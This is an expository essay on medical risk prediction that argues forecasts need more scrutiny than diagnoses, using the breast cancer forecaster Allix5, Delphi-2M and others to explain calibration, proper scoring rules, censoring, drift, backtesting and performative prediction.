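# Why forecasts may need more scrutiny than diagnoses

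## What diagnoses and forecasts claim, and how each is checked

A diagnosis is a statement about whether a condition is present. A forecast is a statement, usually a probability, about an event that has not yet happened. Medicine uses both, often based on the same evidence. A radiologist who looks at a woman's mammogram and concludes "this scan shows cancer" is making a diagnosis. Software that processes the same images and returns "this woman has a 4% chance of cancer within five years" is making a forecast. The two statements differ in what would show them to be wrong, how long that takes, and who can find out, which is why we should ask whether forecasts need more scrutiny.

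Doctors can check the radiologist's statement within weeks by doing a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample. The biopsy is the reference standard, the test or judgement that evaluators treat as the truth. If the sample contains no cancer, the radiologist was probably wrong about this woman.

The woman with the 4% score may stay healthy for five years or develop cancer in the third, and either outcome is consistent with the forecast. Of every 100 such women, 96 should stay healthy and 4 should develop cancer. To find a mistake in the number, somebody has to gather many women with scores near 4%, wait until the horizon (the time between a forecast and the date by which its outcome is known) has passed for all of them, and count the cancers. A manufacturer, research group or regulator with thousands of records can do this, but the woman and her doctor cannot.

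One such program, Clairity's Allix5, is on the American market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it on 30 May 2025 (FDA, 2025). It produces a five-year percentage from a screening mammogram, and its authorised use excludes diagnosis. According to the agency's summary of the evidence, republished in Innolitics' *Allix5*, the percentage is the expected proportion of women with similar mammogram features who will be diagnosed with breast cancer or develop it within five years. Biopsy is the reference standard here too, but it can only settle who had cancer. To count a woman as free of cancer, the evaluators needed a mammogram or a negative biopsy from at least five years after the original scan. If she had neither and no cancer had been found, they classed the case as ambiguous and gave it a probability between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no.

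### Diagnostic and prognostic prediction

Clinical methodologists distinguish between diagnostic and prognostic prediction. In the 2015 reporting guideline TRIPOD (*Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*), a diagnostic model estimates the probability that a disease is present at the moment of prediction, and a prognostic model estimates the probability that an event will occur within a certain period afterwards. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), which replaced the guideline, keeps this distinction but has one 27-item checklist for both kinds of model.

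Machine learning has no separate words for diagnoses and forecasts. In *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research*, Costa, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) point out that statisticians and machine-learning researchers call a model "predictive" whenever it estimates something unknown, including a disease already visible in an image.

Which information a model may use depends on timing. Costa and colleagues built a model of depression in pregnancy from survey data on 5,372 women. The most informative variable was an anxiety questionnaire, which the women filled in at the same time as the depression questionnaire. A diagnostic model could use that variable, but it would not be available for a forecast made at the start of pregnancy. When the team kept only what a clinic would know or could easily ask at that point, 15 of more than 83 variables remained. They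 call the result a prognostic model, but the survey was cross-sectional. Women reported their circumstances and symptoms at the same time, so the study did not compare any forecast with later symptoms.

Diagnoses and forecasts are sometimes hard to tell apart. A patient with worsening heart failure under continuous monitoring may pass from "at risk" to "ill" without a clear moment of change, so *Clinical Predictive Modeling of Heart Failure* separates diagnosis from prognosis by whether signs and symptoms have appeared.

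### Measuring a probability

Evaluators use the same statistics for diagnostic and prognostic models. Discrimination is how well a model ranks people who have the condition, or who will have the event, above those who do not. Its usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains the AUC through pairs of one person with the event and one without. It is the share of pairs in which the person with the event had the higher predicted probability. For example, if two women who developed cancer had scores of 6% and 2%, and three who did not had 4%, 3% and 1%, there are six pairs. The 6% is higher than all three scores in the second group, and the 2% is higher only than the 1%, so four of the six pairs are in the right order and the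 AUC is 0.67. Chance gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Allix5 reached an AUC of 0.70 on 77,511 exams from 44,112 patients. Of the 1,723 exams that counted as cancers within five years, 439, or about a quarter, came from patients who already had cancer, which the evaluators defined as a biopsy-proven cancer within 90 days of a suspicious reading of the same mammogram. The AUC fell to 0.66 when they left out those exams, so part of the apparent skill at forecasting was skill at diagnosis. Programs trained for diagnosis can also have some skill at forecasting. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes a comparison by Arasu and colleagues in which three programs trained to detect existing cancers had five-year AUCs between 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.67 for Mirai, a model trained to forecast, and 0.61 for the traditional Tyrer-Cuzick risk model.

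The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If Clairity divided every percentage by 100, the woman's 4% would become 0.04%, but the AUC would stay the same. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, would get worse. If the scores are well calibrated, about 40 of every 1,000 women with a score of 4% will develop cancer. If 80 do, the forecasts were half what they should have been.

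A diagnostic model, like a forecasting model, can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, had an AUC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women that Van Calster and colleagues reanalysed. But 434 of the tumours were malignant, 23% more than the model's probabilities added up to. Conversely, a forecaster who gives every woman the average risk is perfectly calibrated on the whole group but has an AUC of 0.5.

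A model's average prediction can also be correct when its individual probabilities are too extreme. Suppose a model gives one group of women a 1% risk and an equally large group 7%, while the true frequencies are 3% and 5%. The average is correct at 4%, but the spread is too wide. Statisticians measure this with the calibration slope, which is 1 when the spread is right and lower when it is too wide. For BOADICEA, another breast cancer model, *Incorporating Continuous Mammographic Density Into the BOADICEA Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Model* reports a slope of 0.98 for five-year risk with the full set of inputs.

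To check a risk forecast, researchers commonly sort people into ten equal groups by predicted risk and compare the prediction with the outcome in each group, as in *Evaluating mammographic density′s contribution to improve a breast cancer risk model*. The FDA's summary makes this comparison for Allix5, first including and then excluding the cancers that were already present. Four of the ten groups are enough to show the pattern.

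| Group by predicted risk | Predicted, all exams | Observed, all exams | Predicted, without current cancers | Observed, without current cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 0.91% | 0.67% | 0.91% | 0.64% |
| Eighth tenth | 3.63% | 4.31% | 3.61% | 3.75% |
| Ninth tenth | 4.48% | 4.94% | 4.45% | 4.24% |
| Highest tenth | 9.05% | 9.19% | 8.65% | 5.73% |

A score of 4% falls between the eighth and ninth groups, where predicted and observed risk are close. In the highest group, the forecasts match the outcomes only if existing cancers are included. Without them, the software overestimated the risk by about half. The label now carries a caution about scores above 5%.

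Even when predicted and observed cancer rates agree well within each group, the predicted risk can be wrong for a particular woman. If 500 women have a true risk of 2% and another 500 have a true risk of 6%, a model that gives all of them a 4% risk predicts 40 cancers, and about 40 will occur. Van Calster and colleagues use the term "strong calibration" only when a model's predicted risk is correct for every combination of its predictors, which they consider unachievable in practice.

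The Brier score combines discrimination and calibration in one number. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 4% forecast scores (0.04 − 0)² = 0.0016 if the woman stays healthy and (0.04 − 1)² = 0.9216 if she develops cancer. If every woman in a group gets this forecast and 4% develop cancer, the average is 0.0384.

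That result takes no skill, even though it looks excellent. Anyone who gives every person the overall frequency p will score p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an event that happens half the time and 0.0384 for one that happens 4% of the time. Weather forecasters correct for this with a skill score, which *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) defines as one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to p(1 − p). A model with a Brier score of 0.0365 on this group would have a skill score of about 0.05, a 5% improvement on giving everyone the overall frequency.

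Glenn Brier devised the score in 1950 for meteorologists. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, recount, he was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Rules with this quality are now called proper scoring rules: a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If she believes the probability is q and reports p, her expected penalty is

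q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

and the last term vanishes only when p equals q. With a belief of 4%, an honest report costs 0.0384 on average, a report of 0% costs 0.0400 and a report of 10% costs 0.0420.

Other rules that look reasonable reward false reports. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) lists the absolute difference between forecast and outcome as an improper rule. In the same example, an honest 4% receives an average penalty of 0.0768 under this rule, while a report of 0% receives 0.0400, so the forecaster does best by telling every woman that her risk is 0%. Counting right and wrong answers at a 50% cut-off is less perverse, but *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that it gives the same score to forecasts on the same side of the cut-off, such as 4% and 40%. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can also rank a pair of imperfect forecasters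 differently, even with unlimited data.

### Four claims about forecasts

The argument that forecasts need more scrutiny than diagnoses rests on four separate claims:

1. The check on a forecast comes late.
2. One outcome never refutes one probability.
3. Action on a forecast alters the outcome.
4. Nobody sees the outcome under the other decision.

Some forecasts take much longer to check than others. A forecast of tomorrow's rain can be checked tomorrow, but a five-year cancer score from December 2026 can't be checked until December 2031, when the clinic may have different scanners and different patients. Costa and colleagues think prognostic modelling is harder than diagnostic modelling because the associations a model relies on can change over time. Diagnoses, including those given as probabilities, usually avoid this problem because a doctor can often apply the reference standard straight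 away. Delay also affects how many outcomes an evaluator can collect.

A single outcome cannot refute a probabilistic diagnosis either, unless the probability was 0% or 100%. If ADNEX gives a tumour a 10% chance of being malignant, the surgeon's finding does not refute that estimate, whether the tumour turns out to be benign or malignant. "This scan shows cancer" and "a 4% chance within five years" therefore differ partly because the first is a flat assertion and the second is a probability, a difference that has nothing to do with the future. If a doctor tells a patient that he will certainly be dead by spring, one outcome can refute that forecast.

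Forecasts do differ from diagnoses in that acting on a forecast can change the outcome. According to the FDA's summary, American guidelines typically recommend extra screening or preventive measures once five-year risk passes a threshold such as 1.7% or 3.0%. A woman with a score of 4% is above both. If she takes a preventive drug, she may avoid a cancer she would otherwise have had, which will make the forecast look too high. If she has extra scans, they may find a tumour within five years that would otherwise have surfaced in the seventh, which will make the forecast look too low. Acting on a radiologist's opinion can't change whether it was right, because the tumour either was or wasn't in the breast on the day of the scan. Proper scoring rules don't solve this problem for forecasts, because the proof above holds q fixed while the forecaster chooses p.

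A missing outcome is a different problem from an altered one. If the woman takes the drug and stays well, no later test on her can show whether the drug prevented a cancer or she was never going to have one. This problem doesn't arise when checking whether a diagnosis was correct, but it does when checking whether treating the diagnosed patient helped, because that depends on a forecast of what would have happened without treatment.

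A single outcome can't show whether a stated probability was right, but this applies to probabilistic diagnoses as well as forecasts, so it is no reason to treat forecasts more strictly. After either one, we also can't observe what would have happened if a different treatment decision had been made. Forecasts differ because they can be checked only after a delay and can influence the outcomes they predict. These differences have to be weighed against the difficulty of checking diagnoses against imperfect reference standards.

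*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* instead treats diagnostic errors as the more pressing danger, because false positives and false negatives have immediate clinical consequences, while a forecast leads to closer surveillance. That is true of much cancer screening, but some forecasts lead to more drastic decisions. After a cardiac arrest, for example, doctors who expect a poor recovery may stop life support.

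### Validation, monitoring and oversight

Scrutiny can come before a model is in use, while it is in use, or from outside. Validation happens before use, and it is a stronger check when the test data differ more from the data used to build the model. When Costa and colleagues randomly split the women in their depression study into building and testing groups, their model's typical error was 5.31 to 5.40 points on a 30-point scale. When they built the model on women from Western and Central Europe and tested it on women from South America, Israel and Turkey, the error was 5.49 to 5.60. The difference is small, but larger than the differences between the statistical methods they compared. They also reviewed 22 published mental health models and found that only four had a test on external data, while five reported no test on separate data. Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such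 thing as a validated prediction model" and call the work "evaluation" instead, to avoid ambiguity and harmonise terminology.

Clairity's main study was retrospective. The company ran its software on old mammograms whose five-year results were already in the records, so it did not have to wait for outcomes. Because no doctor had acted on the scores, the study was a clean test of the forecasts when nobody uses them, but it cannot show what happens once doctors do. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue more generally that high retrospective accuracy does not establish usefulness in care. They call for prospective validation, studies of clinical impact and surveillance after deployment.

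The delay and the influence of the scores also complicate monitoring during use. Clairity plans to track changes in mammography equipment and site-level statistics that may signal drift. These signs can appear within months and can show that the scores have shifted, but checking whether the new scores are wrong requires waiting to see who develops cancer.

Oversight is scrutiny by people who neither built the model nor depend on it. The FDA requires makers of this type of software to justify their reference standard for a future outcome, compare predicted with observed risk across the whole range of scores, and have procedures for telling users how the device currently performs. Five-year outcomes for women scanned in the month of the authorisation will be due in May 2030.

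## How much time and how many outcomes it takes to test a forecast

Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 10% risk of some event, and the true figure is 15%. To discover the error, a hospital has to follow enough of these patients to tell 15% from 10% despite the play of chance. Statisticians usually ask for a test at the 5% level with 80% power. Such a test raises a false alarm 5% of the time if the model is right, and detects the error 80% of the time if the true risk is 15%. The number of patients it needs is

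n = [1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.15 × 0.85)]² / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 315

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. Among 315 patients, a correct model implies about 32 events and a true risk of 15% implies about 47. The hospital rejects the 10% figure if it counts 42 or more, or 21 or fewer.

If 100 patients a year receive this score, it takes just over three years to enrol the 315 needed for either test. When the 10% is a diagnosis, such as the probability that a tumour is malignant, and a biopsy settles each case within a week, the test ends within a week of the last enrolment. When the 10% is a five-year forecast, the test takes just over eight years, because the last patient must be followed for five years after she enrols. A hospital that starts in January 2027 would finish testing the diagnostic model in early 2030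 and the forecast in early 2035.

The forecast's five-year horizon adds a fixed wait, so it matters most where patients are plentiful. With 1,000 patients a year, testing the diagnosis takes about four months and testing the forecast takes five years and four months. When the error is small or few patients receive a given score, the shortage of patients is the bigger obstacle, and it affects diagnoses just as much. Distinguishing a true risk of 12% from a stated 10% takes about 1,850 people. At 100 patients a year, enrolment takes more than 18 years, so the five-year wait for outcomes adds relatively little.

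These figures are for a single score. To test a whole model, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 people who have the event and ideally 200 or more. They drew samples of different sizes from a large dataset and checked how well they could measure the performance of six published models with each. If 4% of people have the event, a study needs 5,000 people to get 200 events.

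Smaller tests can mislead badly. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 tests of a model that predicts which covid-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital, with 100 patients in each test. They generated the outcomes from the model's own probabilities, so its predicted risks were exactly correct in every test. Yet across the tests, the estimated frequency of deterioration ranged from 0 to about 30% among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, and from about 60% to 100% at a predicted risk of 90%. Riley and colleagues treat fixed minimums such as 100 events only as a starting point, and calculate the required sample size from the expected event rate and the spread of the model's predictions. They also note that tests of diagnostic models typically use a cross-sectional study, in which researchers examine each patient once,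 while tests of prognostic models need a cohort that researchers follow over time.

### Levels of calibration

How many outcomes a test needs also depends on how strict it is. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four levels of calibration. The least demanding, mean calibration, requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall event rate. Failing even this test can greatly change how many people are treated. In a study of 2 million patients, two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, had almost the same AUC (0.771 and 0.776), but NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham 206.

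Weak calibration adds the calibration slope, which is above 1 when the predictions are spread too narrowly and below 1 when they are too extreme. Evaluators report it with the calibration intercept, which should be 0 and is negative when the model overestimates risk. One model of coronary artery disease was developed at 18 European and American centres. Among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, it had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, so its estimates were both too high and too extreme. Like ADNEX, this is a diagnostic model.

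Moderate calibration, the next level, requires predicted and observed risk to agree across the whole range of predictions. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 people with the event and 200 without. Even large samples often have few people at the top of the range. *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* found good calibration up to a risk of about 17%, but only about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% had cancer. About 92% of the patients had predictions below 17.5%, so the error at higher risks had little effect on the average.

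Strong calibration, the strictest level, is out of reach, but evaluators can check particular subgroups. For example, *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* compared calibration by race, gender, hospital and type of insurance. Each subgroup needs enough outcomes of its own. If a group makes up a fifth of the patients in the opening example, only 20 of its members a year receive a 10% score. Enrolling 315 of them takes almost 16 years, and testing a five-year forecast takes almost 21, because the last patients enrolled must be followed for five more years.

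A model can pass all of these tests and still be useless. If doctors treat patients whose risk is above 20%, a well-calibrated model that gives everyone a risk between 8% and 12% never changes a decision. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports narrow ranges of this kind for some diseases in Delphi-2M, a model that forecasts more than 1,000 diseases from a person's health history. Delphi-2M's predictions for asthma stay close to the average for the person's age and sex, while its predictions for septicaemia and death vary widely between people.

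A forecast that is well calibrated at one horizon may be poorly calibrated at another. *ITU-DESC* (2026) describes a dementia score that ranked people about equally well over different periods, with an AUC for Alzheimer's disease of 0.868 at five years and 0.866 at ten. But turning the score into a probability required fitting a separate conversion for each horizon. Early outcomes can therefore give some assurance about a ranking, but testing a ten-year probability requires ten-year outcomes. In the comparisons in *TraCeR* (2025), predictions from an established model, DynamicDeepHit, moved further above and below the observed frequencies as the horizon lengthened.

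Models can also rank patients by risk less accurately when they predict further ahead. At one outside site, the AUC of the pancreatic cancer model *PANCDetect* was 0.711 for predictions six months ahead and 0.584 for predictions five years ahead. Part of that decline came from having fewer patients to train on at longer intervals. *Evaluation of trajectory analysis for disease risk assessment*, a review of models built on health records, found that performance fell when researchers removed the data from just before the diagnosis. Those last entries may show that a doctor already suspects the disease. Long-range forecasts tend to be the least accurate, and they also take the longest to check.

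### Patients who drop out or die before the horizon

The eight-year estimate assumes that the hospital learns what happened to all 315 patients, but some will move away, withdraw, or reach the end of the study before their five years are up. Statisticians call such outcomes censored, meaning that the hospital knows only that the patient had no event up to a certain date. In the Allix5 evaluation, the outcomes of women without five years of follow-up were censored.

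Risk estimates can be wrong if they don't properly account for patients who leave before the period ends. Suppose 1,000 patients have a true five-year risk of 10%. In the first half of the period, 50 have the event, and then 300 of the other 950 leave. In the second half, 34 of the remaining 650 have the event, for a total of 84. Dividing 84 by 1,000 gives 8.4%, which is too low because some of the patients who left had events that the hospital never saw. Dividing by the 700 patients with a known outcome gives 12%, which is too high because it excludes 300 people who went half the period without an event. The standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates the chance of staying event-free in each half from the patients still under observation and multiplies the two: 950/1,000 × 616/650 = 0.90, a risk of 10%.

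This only works if the people who leave have the same risk as the people who stay. If the sickest patients move to nursing homes or other hospitals, the estimate will be too low, and no one can detect the error from the records alone. When a biopsy result arrives within a week, patients have little time to leave.

Censoring limits which horizons researchers can test. *Graph-Enhanced Disease Trajectory Discovery and Temporal Endpoint Forecasting* (2026) describes a model built on MIMIC, a database of patients from a Boston hospital. Its developers planned a ten-year test on the later patients but found too few without the event, so they cut the horizon to three years. Confirming that a patient went ten years without an event takes ten years of follow-up, while an event can be recorded as soon as it happens. The database also misses events outside its own hospital system, so a patient who has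 a stroke elsewhere can appear not to have had one.

Deaths from other causes have to be handled differently from dropouts. Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario*, studied 710 men in Turin with prostate cancer that had not spread. Within five years, 48 developed metastases and 83 died of other causes. Those deaths are a competing risk, because a man who dies of a heart attack can't later develop metastases. If an analyst treats the 83 as dropouts, the calculation estimates the share of men who would develop metastases if nothing else could kill them, which is higher than the share who actually will. Before anyone can check a forecast for elderly or very ill patients, its makers have to specify which of these two shares it estimates.

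### Drift

By the time the outcomes are known, the patients and their care may have changed. Methodologists call the resulting loss of accuracy drift. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of in vitro fertilisation. European clinics have been transferring fewer embryos at a time and freezing more for later use, which may alter the calibration of models that predict live birth. Acting on a model's forecasts can also cause drift, but these clinics would have changed their practice without any model.

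Thorough testing beforehand doesn't prevent drift. The covid-19 model in Riley and colleagues' simulation was built on data from 66,705 patients. When its developers tested it on another 8,239 in London, its calibration slope was 0.96. Then vaccines arrived, and Riley and colleagues judged that the model needed a new test. For slow diseases, the gap between development and test is much longer. *Accounting for Heavy Censoring in Evaluating the Risk Stratification Abilities* (2025) concerns four models that forecast when people will be diagnosed with Huntington disease, an inherited brain disorder. All four came from cohorts that had ended more than ten years earlier, and researchers had evaluated them only on the data used to build them.

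Several recent studies have measured how much calibration models lose on new patients:

- **Alzheimer's disease.** For *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026), researchers trained models on people who enrolled in an American research cohort in 2004–2005 and tested them on people who enrolled between 2010 and 2021. The AUC held up, but the calibration slope was 2.06, so the predictions were far too moderate. With a slope of 2 and no error in the average, predictions of 40% and 60% should be about 30% and 70%. The share of people who developed the disease differed by 32.8 percentage points between the two periods. This came from differences in recruitment, so the study does not show how much calibration an ordinary clinic would lose over the same years.
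- **Liver surgery.** Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, compared patients from six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. The more the patients and outcomes at two hospitals differed, the worse a model from one was calibrated at the other, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy. A model that passes a test at one outside hospital may therefore fail at the next. The comparison was between places, however, and not between periods.
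- **Kidney disease.** Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models on 400 patients from a hospital in India. All five had an AUC of 1.00 on held-out patients from the same hospital. On 97 patients from Boston, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, and the average gap between predicted and observed risk was between 0.68 and 0.76. A program that declared all 97 certain to have the disease would have had a gap of 0.76.

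The kidney result is the most dramatic of the three but the weakest evidence about forecasts. The models were estimating whether patients already had kidney disease, which is a diagnosis. The Boston records were a demonstration set that the database's publishers released for workshops and software development. They lacked seven of the models' 24 inputs, so Eniolade filled these in with typical values from the Indian patients. Eniolade calls the exercise a stress test and says it does not estimate performance in any real clinic.

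A model can also stay well calibrated after a large change in treatment. Of the Turin men, 42.5% had their prostate removed within six months of diagnosis, and Zugna and colleagues simulated what would have happened if none had. Metastases rose from 6.8% to 7.4% and deaths from other causes from 11.7% to 14.9%. The original model remained well calibrated in the simulated group, with a slope of 1.07. The simulation is reliable only if the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of surgery and the outcome. If surgeons chose healthier men for unrecorded reasons, the extra deaths are partly an artefact.

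Hospitals can often correct a drifting model by recalibrating it, which means adjusting its probabilities to fit recent outcomes. In the Alzheimer's study, a simple method brought the slope close enough to 1 that the researchers could no longer detect an error. A more flexible method, fitted to the same 205 people, overcorrected and produced a slope of 0.14. The outcomes used to recalibrate a diagnostic model may be only a few weeks old, but a five-year forecast has to be recalibrated on patients who received their scores at least five years ago, so the correction may already be out of date when the hospital applies it.

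By the time an eight-year test ends, the hospital may have replaced the model or abandoned the standard of care under which it was tested. Meanwhile, new models appear quickly. According to AJMC's *Lung Cancer Risk Models Are Multiplying Faster Than They Can Be Validated* (2026), a review counted 91 new tools for lung cancer screening and lung nodules, few of which had been externally validated or checked for calibration.

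### Backtesting on old records

Researchers usually avoid the wait by running a backtest, such as Clairity's study of old mammograms. They give the model only what was known on a past date and compare its forecasts with what happened afterwards. If the records are complete, they can test a ten-year forecast in an afternoon.

The patients in a backtest received the care of their time. In December 2026, the most recent people with a complete ten-year outcome are those whose records stopped in December 2016, so a backtest can't include any effect of a drug or screening programme that arrived later. It also can't show what happens once doctors act on the forecasts. Researchers must keep the information available on the past date strictly separate from what came later, which is especially difficult with language models because their training data may include the outcomes.

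Delphi-2M shows how much a backtest can establish. It has 2.2 million parameters and is a modified version of GPT-2, an early language model. It processes diagnosis codes instead of words, each with the person's age at the time, together with sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. It produces a daily rate λ for every disease and for death. The probability of a diagnosis within a year is 1 − exp(−365.25λ), so a rate of 0.00029 a day gives about 10%. The chance that a particular event comes next is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, so the model takes competing risks into account.

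Shmatko and colleagues trained the model on records through June 2020 from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large research cohort, and then tested it in several ways.

| People tested | What the model had to predict | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 100,639 other UK Biobank participants, same years | Next diagnosis | 0.76 |
| The same participants | Diagnosis, using only entries from at least ten years before it | 0.70 |
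| 471,057 UK Biobank participants, later years | Diagnoses from July 2021 to July 2022, using data to mid-2020 | 0.69 |
| 1.93 million people in Denmark | Diagnoses in 2017, using data to the start of 2016 | 0.67 |

The first two tests used new people but covered the same years as the training data. The model had already learned from other participants how British doctors diagnosed and treated disease in that period, so these tests can't detect drift. The other two are better evidence because they have a strict cut-off date, and the Danish one also applies the model in another country without retraining it. The drop from 0.69 to 0.67 between countries is small. But both tests skip a year after the cut-off and then count one year of diagnoses, so neither tests forecasts more than two years ahead.

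The statistician Mark van de Wiel, in VVSOR's *From Data to Diagnosis*, criticizes the ten-year figure for treating the forecasts as yes-or-no predictions, although the model also predicts when a disease will occur. He could not tell from the paper whether the task was to identify people who would develop diabetes after ten years or people who would have it by then. The second task is easier because it includes early cases. The paper's methods section describes withholding the entries from the years just before each diagnosis, which suggests the task was the harder one, but his objection about timing still applies.

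The evidence on calibration also comes mostly from short-range predictions. Shmatko and colleagues compared predicted and observed rates in five-year age brackets, using predictions made less than a year ahead, and found a close match. That result is useful for planning next year's hospital beds, but it doesn't test the ten-year probabilities.

To test longer forecasts, the team gave Delphi-2M the history of each of about 63,600 participants up to the age of 60, had it simulate one possible future for each, and compared these futures with what had happened. Across the whole group, the simulated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 matched the observed ones well. The match was much looser for individuals, with 17% of the simulated diagnoses correct in the first year and fewer than 14% after 20 years. A simulation that used only age and sex achieved 12% to 13%. The claim that Delphi-2M gives meaningful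 estimates for up to 20 years is therefore well supported for populations, but a person's medical history adds very little to a forecast 20 years ahead.

The old records also have flaws that a backtest on the same source can't expose. UK Biobank recruited living volunteers, mostly aged 40 to 70, so nobody in it died before joining. This distorts the model's estimates of mortality and of diseases that often kill. Only some participants' files contain hospital records, and this affects Delphi-2M's predictions. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicts rates about ten times higher for people who already have another hospital entry. Some of that difference is real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues think some of it reflects how the data were collected. If the test files have the same gaps, the model's score improves whether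 it predicts who will fall ill or just who has hospital records.

A ten-year test starting from the model's 2020 cut-off can't finish before mid-2030, and a twenty-year test can't finish before 2040.

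## How a published forecast can change what it predicts

A backtest can't show how people will react to a forecast once they see it. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up, so the forecast is self-defeating. A credit forecast can be self-fulfilling. If a bank expects a customer to default, it may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict are called performative predictions.

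In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible using economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey of the field, *Performative Prediction*, he thought any forecast published with enough authority and reach would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. He believed this problem affected predictions about society in general, but not predictions of natural events.

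### A forecast that comes true after publication

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered this argument for prices, and Herbert Simon answered it for elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which have no effect on events, from public ones, and asked when a public forecast would still come true. All three concluded that there is always some public forecast that would come true if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

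Suppose a navigation service announces a probability p that a certain road will jam this evening. Let R(p) be the probability of a jam once drivers have heard the announcement, and suppose that

R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p

If the service announces a 0% chance of a jam, many drivers take the road and it jams on 80% of evenings. A researcher who privately predicts 80% is then correct. But if the service publishes her figure, many drivers stay away and the road jams on only 32% of evenings. A published forecast is accurate only at the fixed point, where the announced chance p equals the resulting jam rate R(p). Solving 0.8 − 0.6p = p gives p = 0.5, so if the service announces 50%, the road jams on half of all evenings.

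The same argument works for any continuous response. A square graph can show this, with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, both from 0 to 1. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right. The curve of R starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Because the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

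A diagnosis can't change the condition it describes, so only one probability is right. A published forecast can change the outcome, so more than one probability may be right. There is still only one if a higher forecast makes the event less likely, as when drivers avoid a road because a traffic jam is forecast, but there can be several if a higher forecast makes the event more likely. For example, a weak bank might survive if analysts forecast its survival and collapse if they forecast its collapse, and the analysts would be right in both cases.

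The theorem shows that a fixed point exists, but not how to find it. A service that doesn't know R could publish the frequency it observed after its last announcement. Starting from 80%, it would publish 32%, then 61%, 44% and 54%, and eventually approach 50%. This method fails when the response is stronger. If R(p) = 1 − p, the service alternates between 80% and 20% forever, even though an announcement of 50% would have come true.

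The assumption of continuity also fails when institutions act only on forecasts above a threshold. Suppose a school gives extra help to students whose predicted risk of dropping out is above 20%, and this help lowers one group's risk from 24% to 12%. No prediction can be accurate for this group, because 12% drop out if the prediction is above 20% and 24% drop out if it is 20% or less.

### Stable and optimal models

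The 1954 papers dealt with a single public number. A machine-learning model makes a separate forecast for each person, from features such as age or income, and is rarely perfect even when nobody acts on its forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to such models. It is a revised version of the paper that founded the field in 2020.

Their central device is the distribution map, D(θ). Here θ stands for the parameters of a model, and D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes in the population once people are using that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same whichever model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues drop that assumption and judge a model by its performative risk,

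PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

where Z is one person's features and outcome, and ℓ is the loss, such as the squared error in the Brier score. The model affects this number twice, through its forecasts and through the data.

A model is performatively stable if it fits the data produced by its own use at least as well as any other model would. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that its own use would produce. Without performative effects, the two definitions are equivalent. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models can differ, using a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same example can be retold about a lender whose customers have unusually insecure finances.

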